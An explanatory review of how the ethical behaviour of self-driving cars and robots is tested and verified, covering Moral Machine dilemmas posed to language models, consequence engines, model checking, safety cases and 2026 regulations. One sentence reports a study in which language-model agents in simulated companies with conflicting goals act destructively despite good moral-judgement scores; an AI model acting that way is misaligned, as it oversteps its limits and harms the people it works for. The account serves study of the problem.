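Scenarios are written in a small language based on the earlier language SCENEST. Each description specifies the map, the car and the pedestrians, with their positions and speeds. One example puts a Lincoln in San Francisco with a male and a female pedestrian. A program takes an existing scenario, changes a feature such as a pedestrian's age or the number of people in a lane, runs both versions and checks whether the required relations between them hold. If they do, the results guide further changes.

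The researchers tried this on one system, the driver built into the commercial simulator VIRES VTD. They started the car too fast to stop in time, for example at 100 km/h. In one scenario, a woman was on a zebra crossing straight ahead and a girl was in the lane to the left. The car tended to avoid the woman and was more likely to hit the girl. In another scenario, it hit a pedestrian instead of a boar.

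The first result is doubtful evidence of a preference for adults. Swapping the woman and the girl would test this. If the car still went left, it would be avoiding whatever is straight ahead, regardless of age. The paper describes no such swap and gives no counts, though it refers readers to further results online. Even a real difference might come from the car's perception, in which case the remedy would be a better detector. The paper cites a study in which detectors missed children about 20% more often than adults.

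The test also cannot fault the car for approaching a zebra crossing at 100 km/h, because the researchers chose the speed.

### Generating dilemmas for language models

The Moral Machine is a modern version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. It collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Researchers now put similar questions to language models, which some companies are considering using in cars.

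*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) uses dilemmas that a program writes by *constrained randomisation*, as in chip testing, with rules that keep the choice clear. The two groups in a dilemma can differ in species, social status, gender, age, fitness and number. The program also varies whether the car must swerve, whether the people are passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. The language model reads the description and answers "Case 1" or "Case 2".

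Because the details vary at random, the researchers can estimate the effect of each feature separately. The effect is the average change in the probability of being spared when that feature changes. If a model spares the larger group 80% of the time and the smaller one 20%, the effect of group size is 0.6.

That is roughly the human figure. Most of the 52 models leaned the same way as people on basic choices, but often more strongly. For GPT-4, the effect was above 0.9, so it spared the larger group more than 95% of the time. Updates could also reverse a preference, so a test result for one version may not apply to the next. Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers (0.7), and a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly.

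The newest results come from Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, who tested 75 configurations on up to 10,000 dilemmas each. Takemoto treated the nine effects as coordinates and measured the distance D between each model and the human average. Larger models were closer:

D ∝ S<sup>−0.10</sup>

where S is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. A model ten times as large is about 21% closer, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially the small ones. Nearly all the models dated from 2024 and 2025, and the sizes of the proprietary ones were estimates.

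A shorter distance is not necessarily better. On average, people favour the young (0.5), those of high status (0.3), the fit (0.2) and women (0.1), but the German guidelines forbid distinctions based on personal features. A model that ignored these four effects and matched people on the other five would have a distance of √(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.6, the same as the closest of the 52 models. A model that copied people exactly would have a distance of zero and would fail the fairness relation of Tang and colleagues. *Machine Ethics* objects more generally that ethics does not consist in imitating the majority.

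Answering a dilemma is also different from driving. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* points out that the Moral Machine assumes the car recognises everyone and predicts with complete certainty who will die. A real car has to work these things out from its sensors in a fraction of a second. The instructions to the models in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) even stated that nobody would be harmed.

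A model may also fail to act on its own judgements. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models that score well on tests of moral judgement can still act destructively when they work as agents in simulated companies and face conflicting goals. Engineers therefore have to let a language model control a car, at least in simulation, to find out how it would drive.

### The dispute over dilemmas

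Some researchers think dilemmas are the wrong thing to test. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face a dilemma, and that at speeds where dilemmas do arise, it is unlikely to have enough control to choose. According to *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, he also objects that dilemmas treat a question that needs political agreement as a purely moral one.

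Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that braking in a straight line is always the least risky response, because turning uses tyre grip that braking needs and because the car has little information. If Davnall is right, the oracle for these emergencies can simply check that the car braked in a straight line, and the car that hit the girl was wrong to swerve, whoever was in the other lane.

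Many critics think ordinary driving matters more than dilemmas. Suppose cars in some country overtake cyclists a billion times a year, and a software update makes them pass slightly closer, which raises the chance of a serious collision by one in ten million each time. That would cause 100 more serious collisions a year, although no single drive would look like a dilemma. Even *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, which uses dilemmas, acknowledges that they greatly exaggerate the decisions cars will normally face.

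At the other extreme, *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes every junction where a collision is imminent as some form of trolley problem. It proposes training a car's decisions on human feedback, in one version to minimise casualties and in another never to use people as a means.

*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) defends the use of dilemmas more carefully. Keeling argues that they can be useful even if no car ever meets one, just as physicists learn about real gases from a law about ideal gases, which do not exist. In one example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The car can brake, in which case the pedestrians will die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person but saving the crowd. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks braking is permissible,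 so something else must matter too, such as the difference between killing people and letting them die.

Critics reply that real drivers deal in risks, while dilemmas have certain outcomes. Keeling answers with the standard formula for choosing under uncertainty, which picks the action with the highest value of

Σ cr(ω<sub>i</sub>) u(x<sub>i</sub>)

Here cr(ω<sub>i</sub>) is the probability the car assigns to the world being in state ω<sub>i</sub>, and u(x<sub>i</sub>) is how good or bad the outcome would be in that state. A car that estimates a 1% chance of a pedestrian stepping out still needs a value for hitting the pedestrian and a value for braking unnecessarily. Dilemmas can help people choose these values, but not the probabilities.

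The results of Geisslinger and colleagues partly support both sides. Most risks were close to zero with every planner, so a tester who looked only at typical moments would hardly have noticed that one planner was selfish. The differences appeared in the extreme cases, as defenders of dilemmas would expect. But those cases came from a wide range of traffic situations, in which the planner could still choose among many paths and the outcomes were not fixed in advance. Tests like these can show a planner's priorities without forcing it to choose whom to harm.

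### The ethical Turing test

An expert can also serve as the oracle. In an *ethical Turing test*, a machine and an ethicist resolve the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if its choices are similar enough to the ethicist's. The name comes from Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a person's. Charisi and colleagues note that all the objections to the original test also apply to this one.

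A machine tested against an ethicist's answers can give the right answers for the wrong reasons, and then go wrong in the next case. If it has to agree with the ethicist in 90 of 100 cases to pass, and 90 of them are easy, it can pass while getting every hard case wrong. Ethicists also disagree with each other, so the result may depend on who sets the answers.

Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, asked 457 professional ethicists to judge ordinary traffic situations in which nobody's life was at risk. They tended to reach similar judgements even though they favoured different moral theories. This suggests that everyday traffic would be a firmer basis for an ethical Turing test than dilemmas, because ethicists may disagree less about it.

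However, the driver's character had the strongest and most consistent influence on people's judgements, for example whether someone was speeding to get an injured passenger to hospital or because they were drunk. A self-driving car has no character in this sense. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that people may infer one from its driving style, such as how sharply it accelerates and brakes, but an ethicist's judgement of a human driver may not apply to a car that makes the same manoeuvre.

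*Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a Turing test in a driving simulator that assesses how human-like a car's decisions are. A car that cut in as aggressively as some human drivers might do well on such a test, so a good result is not enough to show that a car drives ethically.

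## Testing and proving the behaviour of robots with explicit ethical rules

Testers usually have to infer from how a car drives whose safety its driving system favours. Some experimental robots keep their ethical rules in a separate piece of software that people can read. This lets engineers try to prove that the robot follows its rules, as well as test whether it prevents harm.

### From sensing to action

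*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot that uses a *consequence engine* to simulate each of its possible actions before choosing one. In the paper's example, a person is walking towards a hole and the robot has four possible actions. The robot scores the danger of each action from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with 4 for a low-speed collision.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
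|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous to the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, bumping into the person, which it would normally avoid.

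In a later talk, Winfield (2025) described this choice as the one with the lowest combined score. The two rules agree here, since 8 is lower than 10 or 20. They would disagree if one action destroyed the robot but kept the person completely safe (10 + 0) and another bumped them both (4 + 4). The original rule would pick the first action and the combined score would pick the second, and testing cannot determine which is right.

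For the experiments, the researchers used e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. Robot A had the consequence engine, and robot H stood in for the person. The hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in software, in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. Each decision went as follows:

1. A motion-tracking system measured the position and heading of both robots.
2. A simulator on a laptop ran about 30 possible moves for A, each 10 seconds into the future. It assumed that H would carry on in a straight line at the same speed.
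3. The program scored each move by how close it brought A to its goal, and penalised moves into the hole. If the simulation showed H in danger, a second and stronger score favoured moves towards H.
4. A's controller used these scores to select a move. Half a second later, the process started again with new measurements.

An article on Robohub compares the engine to a governor. The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and blocks bad actions, but does not drive the robot.

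### One robot in danger, then two

On its own, A avoided the hole in every run. When H was heading for the hole, A moved into H's path every time, and H's obstacle avoidance turned it away. The paper does not give the number of runs for these two trials. If each had ten runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%.

The researchers then added a second endangered robot, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. In 33 runs, A saved both robots in three (9%), only one in 16 and neither in 14, so it saved at least one in 58% of runs. With so few runs, the true rate of saving at least one could plausibly be from about 40% to 75%.

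When H and H2 were in equal danger, the scores favoured neither. In one run, A headed for both at once and reached neither in time, which Winfield (2014) calls dithering in *On internal models part 2*. Most of the successes came from noise. The robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, so the simulation sometimes showed H or H2 in danger first, and A set off towards that one. A could cover only 1 metre in 10 seconds, against 0.7 metres for the others, so it rarely had time to save both.

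A rule for choosing between H and H2 would probably have helped. The researchers deliberately left one out because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. This is a reasonable objection to a rule that favours one kind of person, but a weaker objection to choosing at random, which treats both people equally and would probably save one of them more often than switching between them does.

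### Model checking the rescue

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the consequence engine so that they could check it with a model checker. A real arena has infinitely many positions, so they used a grid of 5 × 5 squares with the hole in the middle. The robot can move to any square in one step. Each of two people has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step.

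The rebuilt engine first keeps only the actions with the lowest total harm to people. Among those, it keeps the ones with the least harm to the robot. The robot then takes whichever brings it closest to its goal.

The researchers proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that nobody falls in, because sometimes the hole lies between the robot and the person, and the robot moves only in straight lines. For each person, they proved a weaker property, roughly

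□ (danger ∧ path → □ ¬fallen)

The symbol □ means "always", and the three terms refer to the robot's own information, which the researchers call its beliefs. If the robot has information that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never receives information that they have fallen.

A probabilistic model checker then calculated that the first person never falls and the second falls with probability 0.71875. The robot in the model therefore always saves at least one person, and both stay safe 28% of the time. In the physical trials, at least one person stayed safe 58% of the time and both did 9% of the time. The grid is too crude to predict the trial results because its robot can cross the whole arena in one step.

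The model reveals a flaw in the decision process. Before anyone is in danger, the robot moves to the far corner, the closest it can safely get to its goal. This puts the hole between the robot and the second person. The engine evaluates only one action ahead, so it cannot reject a move that is harmless now but leaves it with no good move later. The property proved for the second person is of little use in these cases, because its condition, that the robot has a safe path, is never met.

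The researchers also checked the engine without any grid. They gave it four unnamed actions and let each have any combination of four predicted outcomes: a person falls, the robot falls, a person is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. That makes 16 combinations per action and 16<sup>4</sup> = 65,536 in all. They proved two properties:

- If the engine selects an action that it predicts will let a person fall, it predicts the same for all the other actions.
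- If it selects an action in which the robot falls, every other action also has the robot falling, or has a person falling or colliding.

These proofs cover every input the engine could receive in that set-up, which allows each outcome at most once per action. The engine adds up the harm to people, so with the scores from the 2014 study, bumping three people (12) would count as worse than one person being killed (10). Near a group of three, an engine with those scores could let one person fall to avoid bumping all three, which would make the first property false.

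### An aircraft that ranks its options

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) proved that a program controlling an uncrewed aircraft chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier version of their work, explains how the program chooses.

The aircraft normally follows the rules of the air. If none of its usual plans works, a planner proposes others and labels each with the principles it might break. Every principle has a rank, and a higher rank means a more serious breach. The program compares two plans by their most serious breaches, and if those are equal, by the next most serious, and so on. For an aircraft low on fuel, the options might be:

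| Landing site | Ranks of the principles it might break |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Field with people | 5, 2 |
| Empty public road | 4, 2 |

The program chooses the road because the field with people has the only 5, and the field with power lines has a 3 where the road has a 2.

The labels do not record how likely a breach is or how much harm it would do. A one-in-a-million risk of hitting a person therefore counts as worse than certain damage to a power line.

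The researchers based the proof on a scenario in which another aircraft keeps approaching head-on. The rules require a right turn. If that fails, the planner offers a left turn, a return to base or an emergency landing. The model checker explored every order in which these might succeed or fail, which took 54 states and less than half a minute per property. The researchers proved that if the chosen plan breaks a principle, every untried plan breaks one that is at least as serious.

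This is slightly weaker than proving that the program always picks the least unethical plan. Returning to base and landing both risk a collision with an aircraft, the most serious breach on the list, but landing also breaks two other principles. A program that tried landing first would still satisfy the property. The researchers note that further properties of the same kind could rule out such a program.

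The proof also assumes that the labels are correct. In this study, the planner was a fixed list the researchers wrote for each scenario. One of the printed programs shows how much depends on these lists. An aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, and it can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a worker, or carry on into a crewed aircraft. The text ranks hitting the crewed aircraft as most serious and damage to the aircraft itself as least serious, but the printed program reverses these ranks.

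This is presumably a misprint, since the researchers report that their aircraft turned left. But an aircraft that used the printed ranks would drive into the crewed aircraft, and a proof that it obeys its ranking would still succeed.

Ghosh and Smith, in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, use simpler labels, marking each movement of an aircraft at an airport as obligatory, permitted or forbidden. They remove the forbidden movements before model checking. Even with 40 obstacles, each query took less than 0.12 seconds, so computing time is not a problem for models this small, but somebody still has to supply the labels. Their main query tests only whether some route leads to take-off, which does not show that the aircraft will take that route.

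### Covering the situations around the robot

The trials and the proofs each give partial evidence about whether the robot keeps people out of the hole. The trials include tracking errors, delays and imperfect steering, but the 33 runs with two endangered robots all used nearly the same layout. The proof about the engine alone covers every combination of predictions but does not check whether they are accurate. If the tracking system misplaces a person by half a metre, the engine can follow its ranking perfectly and the person can still fall in.

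Situation coverage would help to test the predictions. A tester could list situations that differ in how many people are in danger, who will reach the hole first, whether the hole lies between them and the robot, whether they stop or turn on the way, and how they react when the robot blocks their path. H always turned away because its controller made it avoid obstacles, but a real person might step round the robot and fall in. In each situation, the tester would compare what the engine predicted with what happened.

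Nobody appears to have measured this kind of coverage for a robot with a consequence engine. The grid study examined every possible run, but from a single starting layout. With the hole and the goal fixed, the robot and the two people can start in 23 × 22 × 21 = 10,626 arrangements. Checking more of these would show how often the robot's first move stops it from reaching somebody it could have saved.

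### The house that would not evacuate

Tests and proofs both need a statement of what the robot should do. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, divide such statements into two kinds.

The first kind concerns whether the robot applies its ethical theory correctly. Their example comes from Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, who put a robot's ethical reasoning in a separate layer of software in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They demonstrated it with Asimov's three laws of robotics, from science fiction, which rank protecting people above obeying orders and obeying orders above the robot's own survival. A model checker tried every way two or three tasks could compare under these laws. It confirmed that the robot chooses a task that breaks the third law only if all the others break the first or second.

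The second kind of statement specifies what the robot should do in a particular scenario, much like a test. For the aircraft low on fuel, the researchers added an empty field to the three landing sites and checked every combination of available sites. For instance, the aircraft should land on the road only if the empty field is unavailable.

Dennis and Fisher argue that engineers need this second kind of check even if the people affected have read and approved the rules. Their example is a smart home that can turn on the lights and tell people to leave. The home follows the *principle of double effect*, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad effects. One of its conditions is that the bad effect must not be the means to the good one.

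The researchers gave the lights a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety a value of 10. In the model, people could not escape a fire at night without light. The lights were therefore a bad effect used as the means to a good one, which the principle forbids. The house did not evacuate people, although turning on the lights and evacuating them would have had a total value of +9.

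The researchers had not foreseen this, and at first they could not agree on how to correct it. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of the lights being on, rather than a means to anything. A daytime test would have missed the problem because people can see without the lights during the day. Testing all four combinations of fire or no fire and day or night would have revealed it, provided the test oracle required the house to evacuate in a fire.

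### Fuzzy rules for a refused medicine

In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi (2025) consider a care robot whose patient refuses to take a medicine. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again immediately. It uses the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition to estimate the risk to the patient, then chooses an action to suit that risk.

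The rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. For example, "the illness is severe" might be true to degree 0.9. Each rule also has a certainty factor, which expresses how much the experts trust it. To apply a rule with several conditions, the program takes the degree of the least true condition and multiplies it by the certainty factor.

To check the rules, the researchers turned them into a Petri net, a diagram in which circles stand for statements and bars stand for rules. A token in a circle means that its statement is true. When all of a rule's conditions have tokens, the rule places a token on its conclusion. A program can follow the tokens to look for missing links, contradictions, endless loops and redundant rules. The researchers found none of these in the robot's 12 rules.

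They then compared the rules with a reference model discussed with medical experts, and found that the robot's rules ignored the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. The Petri net could not have revealed this omission, because rules without structural errors can still leave out important considerations.

After adding the missing factor, they tried two cases from the reference model. In the first, "severe illness" was true to degree 0.9 and "bad mental condition" to degree 0.8, and the rule had a certainty factor of 0.9. The degree of "high risk" was therefore

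min(0.9, 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.72

which is above the required 0.7. In the second case, "try again later" also had to exceed 0.7, but the researchers calculated only 0.64. They concluded that the robot's model still contained errors.

The reference model may be at fault instead. After the correction, the robot's model has the same certainty factors as the reference model. The second case passes through two rules, each with a factor of 0.8, so even if every condition were completely true, the result could not exceed 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the reference model would fail its own test. Either the certainty factors or the required result would have to change, but the calculation doesn't show which.

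### Preferences that change after deployment

All these checks assume that the robot's ethical rules stay the same. Charisi and colleagues expect that some robots will learn their users' preferences, for example about privacy. Earlier test results and proofs may then no longer apply, as after a software update. If the preferences are spread across the weights of a neural network, there may also be no explicit ranking to base a proof on.

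How thoroughly engineers can check a robot's ethical rules before deployment depends on what the robot is allowed to learn. The aircraft's general policy has four principles: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft and do not damage property. There are 24 ways to rank them without ties, and if learning can only change the order, engineers can check all 24 before deployment. In 12 of them, property ranks above people, so an aircraft choosing between the empty road and the field with people would follow its ranking and land among the people. The engineers could forbid those 12 rankings in advance, but they could not make such a list if the aircraft could also learn new principles or new ways of labelling plans.

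Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, check learned behaviour at the design stage by comparing what an agent does with its stated obligations. They modify its behaviour where the two conflict. If the agent keeps learning afterwards, it needs checking again.

Users can also teach a system badly, whether or not they mean to. Charisi and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Microsoft took it offline 16 hours after its 2016 launch because users had trained it to make objectionable statements.

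Checks during operation can catch some of these changes. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a robot could store what it learns as explicit rules and rerun standard scenarios whenever the rules change. If the aircraft's new ranking made it choose the field with people instead of the road, the check would flag the ranking, and the aircraft could keep its old one. The check can catch only conflicts that arise in the standard scenarios.

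A monitor could also compare the engine's predictions with what happens next, which would reveal errors that a proof about the ranking cannot. If the engine predicts that a person will turn away but the person keeps walking, the robot can try something else, though it may not have time. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 70 cm in the half-second between two of A's decisions, which is more than the width of the hole in the trials.

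For accidents that happen anyway, Charisi and colleagues recommend an *ethical black box*, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, that stores the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning. If it also stored the sensor readings, predictions and scores, investigators could tell whether the robot had misjudged where the person was going or had followed a ranking that someone should have changed.

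## Deciding when testing is enough

Engineers can always run another test, so they need a rule for stopping. They may stop when coverage reaches a target, when the upper bound on the failure rate falls below a limit, when many runs in a row have shown no new kind of failure, or when the budget runs out.

### One car, two test campaigns

Suppose a company wants to test a car on the 60 combinations of junction shape and road user described earlier, and can do up to 70,000 simulated runs. Team A does ten runs of each combination and sees no crashes. Team B draws all 70,000 runs at random from realistic traffic and misses two rare combinations. It sees two crashes of different kinds, the second in run 69,800.

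| Stopping rule | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 60 combinations | Met | Not met |
| Show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 run in 10,000 ends in a crash | Not met | Met |
| See no new kind of crash in the last 500 runs | Met | Not met |
| Spend the budget | Not met | Met |

Team A can't calculate a crash rate because its runs don't follow the frequencies of real traffic. Even if they did, 600 runs without a crash would lower the upper bound on the rate only to 1 in 200. Team B had two crashes, so its upper bound is about 6.3 divided by its number of runs, or 0.9 in 10,000. Team B could fill its coverage gap with 20 more runs, while Team A would need about 30,000 random runs without a crash to show that it meets the limit.

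Team B failed the third rule partly by bad luck. If its second crash had come in run 100, it would have passed with the same number and kinds of crashes. A better guide is an estimate the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next run shows a new kind of failure is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. For Team B this is 2 in 70,000. The estimate requires random runs and a sensible definition of "kind". Counting DoppelTest's duplicate accidents as different kinds, for example, would inflate it.

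Repeated attempts also weaken a stopping rule. A car exactly at the permitted crash rate has a 5% chance of completing the required number of runs without a crash. If the company restarts the test after each crash, with a repair that doesn't change the crash rate, the car has a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. Anyone judging the final result therefore needs to know about the failed attempts.

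In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, tests that reached 100% coverage of each factor produced 127 collisions in 1,024 runs. The results also list a collision and a minimum distance of 30 metres for the same pedestrian scenario, which cannot both be right. A stopping rule based on coverage would end testing without detecting this error.

Running out of money shows nothing about the car. It only limits how strong a claim the company can make.

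### Safety cases

A safety case combines different kinds of evidence in one argument. It starts with a claim, such as "this car is at least as safe as a careful human driver on these streets in daylight". The engineers divide the claim into smaller ones and give evidence for each:

- Coverage figures show which of the listed situations the engineers have tested. They need a separate argument that the list is good enough.
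- Sampled failure rates show how often the car crashes in the modelled traffic.
- Track tests show whether the real car behaves as it did in the simulator.
- Road data show whether the modelled traffic is realistic. After enough miles, they also give a crash rate that does not depend on the simulator.

The main claim may fail if any of the smaller ones is wrong. If the main claim depends on four independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 81%. New evidence can also overturn a claim after the car is on the road. If cars keep driving into construction zones, for example, their makers have to reconsider whether the list of situations to test was good enough.

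### What three standards ask for

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products from the American organisation UL, requires a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. According to the University of York's *Situation hyperspace* (2020), the evidence should combine formal analysis, black-box tests, tests based on the system's internal structure, closed-course tests and public-road tests. Developers work out the details of the argument themselves, and the standard does not set a crash rate or coverage percentage that every vehicle must reach.

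ISO 21448 deals with dangers that arise without any component breaking, such as low sun dazzling a camera. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, explain that the aim is to minimise the set of unknown hazardous scenarios. The developer must then judge whether the remaining risk is low enough. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating that risk but no measure of how completely the scenarios cover the real world. After reviewing 159 articles on scenario generation, Birkemeyer and colleagues concluded that existing techniques did not meet the standard's requirements.

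*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how developers using ISO 21448 set an overall limit on risk and then derive a target for each class of scenario. Suppose the overall limit is one crash per million miles, and the developer allots a fifth of it to cut-ins. If cut-ins occur once every 100 miles, the car meets 10,000 in a million miles and may crash in at most 1 in 50,000 of them. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 150,000 randomly sampled cut-ins without a crash.

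A single limit may also hide differences in severity. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested an AI driving model and measured how much disturbance made its planned path too inaccurate. This threshold was the same for passing another vehicle and for stopping at a signal, but the resulting errors were more severe at the signal. The paper therefore proposes an acceptance criterion with two numbers, one for the threshold and one for the rate of severe errors.

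ISO 34502, published in 2022, is more specific about scenarios. It sets out a process for scenario-based safety evaluation on limited-access highways, such as motorways. Engineers derive critical scenarios from perception problems, the behaviour of other traffic and disturbances to the vehicle's motion, such as a gust of wind. They then check whether the system avoids crashes that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A company following the standard still has to justify the parameter ranges it tests and how densely it samples them.

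### The law at the end of 2026

The rules that the UN vehicle forum adopted in June 2026 consist of a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a Global Technical Regulation that countries can build into their own laws. The UN Regulation cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027, because the UN (2026) sent the draft to governments on 30 July and gave them six months to object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

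The drafts rely more on a safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and on-road monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the technical regulation, notes that there is no single performance figure to meet.

Assessors can run their own tests to check the manufacturer's claims. Guidance that the European Commission proposed in April, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would let assessors use the safety case to choose scenarios and run them in simulation, if the simulator is suitable for those scenarios. A June proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission's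 October list of topics for the next phase of work included how to test whether a safety case is suitable.

The European Union has binding rules for fully automated vehicles that operate in a set area, drive a fixed route or park themselves. The European Commission defines "unreasonable risk" as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle does not pose unreasonable risk, both overall and in each safety-relevant type of scenario, so good performance on empty roads cannot make up for a high risk at crossings.

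Manufacturers choose their own acceptance criteria, but the regulation suggests a limit of 10<sup>−7</sup> deaths per hour of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing that a vehicle meets this limit through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 30 mph, that is 900 million miles, about three times what Waymo had driven by October. Manufacturers therefore need other evidence before launch.

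The rules are more exact about cut-ins. The vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision, when the other vehicle is more than 30 cm into its lane, is above

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the difference in speed, β is the assumed braking of 6 m/s², ρ is the reaction time of 0.1 seconds and τ is the time taken to reach full braking, 0.3 seconds. For a speed difference of 20 km/h, the limit is 0.71 seconds, or a gap of about 4 metres. The careful human driver in the earlier example needs about 10 metres. If passengers are standing or unbelted, the assumed braking is gentler and the gap rises to about 7 metres.

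These limits apply in all weather. A vehicle cannot brake at 6 m/s² on a wet road with half the usual grip, so it would have to start braking before the other vehicle was in its lane, or the manufacturer would have to exclude such roads from the operational design domain.

The assessment "may" include minimum coverage thresholds, but the rules give no percentage. Manufacturers can use simulation if they compare its results with physical tests, but it cannot replace the physical tests the regulation requires.

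The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds tests for cars that park themselves, in preparation for lifting a limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type, starting with these cars. In one test, the assessor places an object in up to eight positions, such as behind a bend or at the foot of a ramp, and the car must stop. The manufacturer specifies the size of the object, which represents the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. A manufacturer that chose an object the size of a standing child would not have to show in this test that the car detects a crawling child. But the car must still avoid all collisions with road users in its path, and the approval authority sets the pass marks and can demand more scenarios.

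The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. If average drivers had four crashes per million miles and careful ones had two, an automated vehicle with three would be safer than average but would not meet the Act's standard. The Act does not list test scenarios or set a coverage figure. The government plans to bring it fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

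**United States.** No federal rule requires a self-driving system to pass scenario tests before sale. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover features such as brakes and airbags. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, asked for views on the draft UN technical regulation in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Countries in the UN agreement behind it are expected to start incorporating the regulation into national law, but a country that decides it cannot do so may give notice of its reasons. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, which in 2026 sought to renew that requirement with fewer reporting duties.

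According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN working party in January that China had based its own regulation on the draft technical regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions.

### How Waymo tests readiness

Waymo has published more about its methods than most developers. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano et al., 2022) describes one method, which tests how Waymo's car responds when another road user creates a danger that requires urgent action. The company collects these situations from human crash data, its own driving and expert knowledge, and runs them in simulation. It then compares the car's collisions and risk of serious injury with those of a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger.

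This test combines two of the stopping rules. The comparison with the model driver sets a limit on failures, and the researchers argue that after years of driving, the collection of scenarios settles into a representative set for the area. New areas and new software can make that set less representative. The test leaves out dangers that Waymo's own car creates, so the company uses other methods for those, including hazard analysis, simulated driving and road tests.

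In a separate comparison using 16 reconstructed fatal crashes, the model driver avoided 10 and Waymo's software avoided 12. This difference is too small to show which is better in general.

Outsiders can compare Waymo's reported crashes and mileage with those of human drivers, as the US insurance institute did, and check whether the published method is reasonable. But they cannot rerun the tests without the software, the simulator and the full set of scenarios, and they do not know how many versions failed before one passed. Under the EU rules, a manufacturer may keep its detailed safety analysis confidential from the public and rival researchers, but it must let the approval authority inspect it.

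### Robots that work near people

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, including those that share a workspace with people, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. Both require the manufacturer to identify hazards, reduce the risks and verify that the protective measures work, but neither sets a target for scenario coverage.

They rely instead on limits that should hold in any situation, such as a maximum speed (250 mm/s in the handover study), a maximum contact force or a minimum distance from people. To set a minimum distance, engineers assume that a person walks straight towards the robot, typically at 1.6 metres per second. If the robot needs half a second to react and stop, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time. If the robot also moves 0.3 metres towards the person before it stops, the two must be at least 1.1 metres apart when it detects the danger, plus a margin for sensor error.

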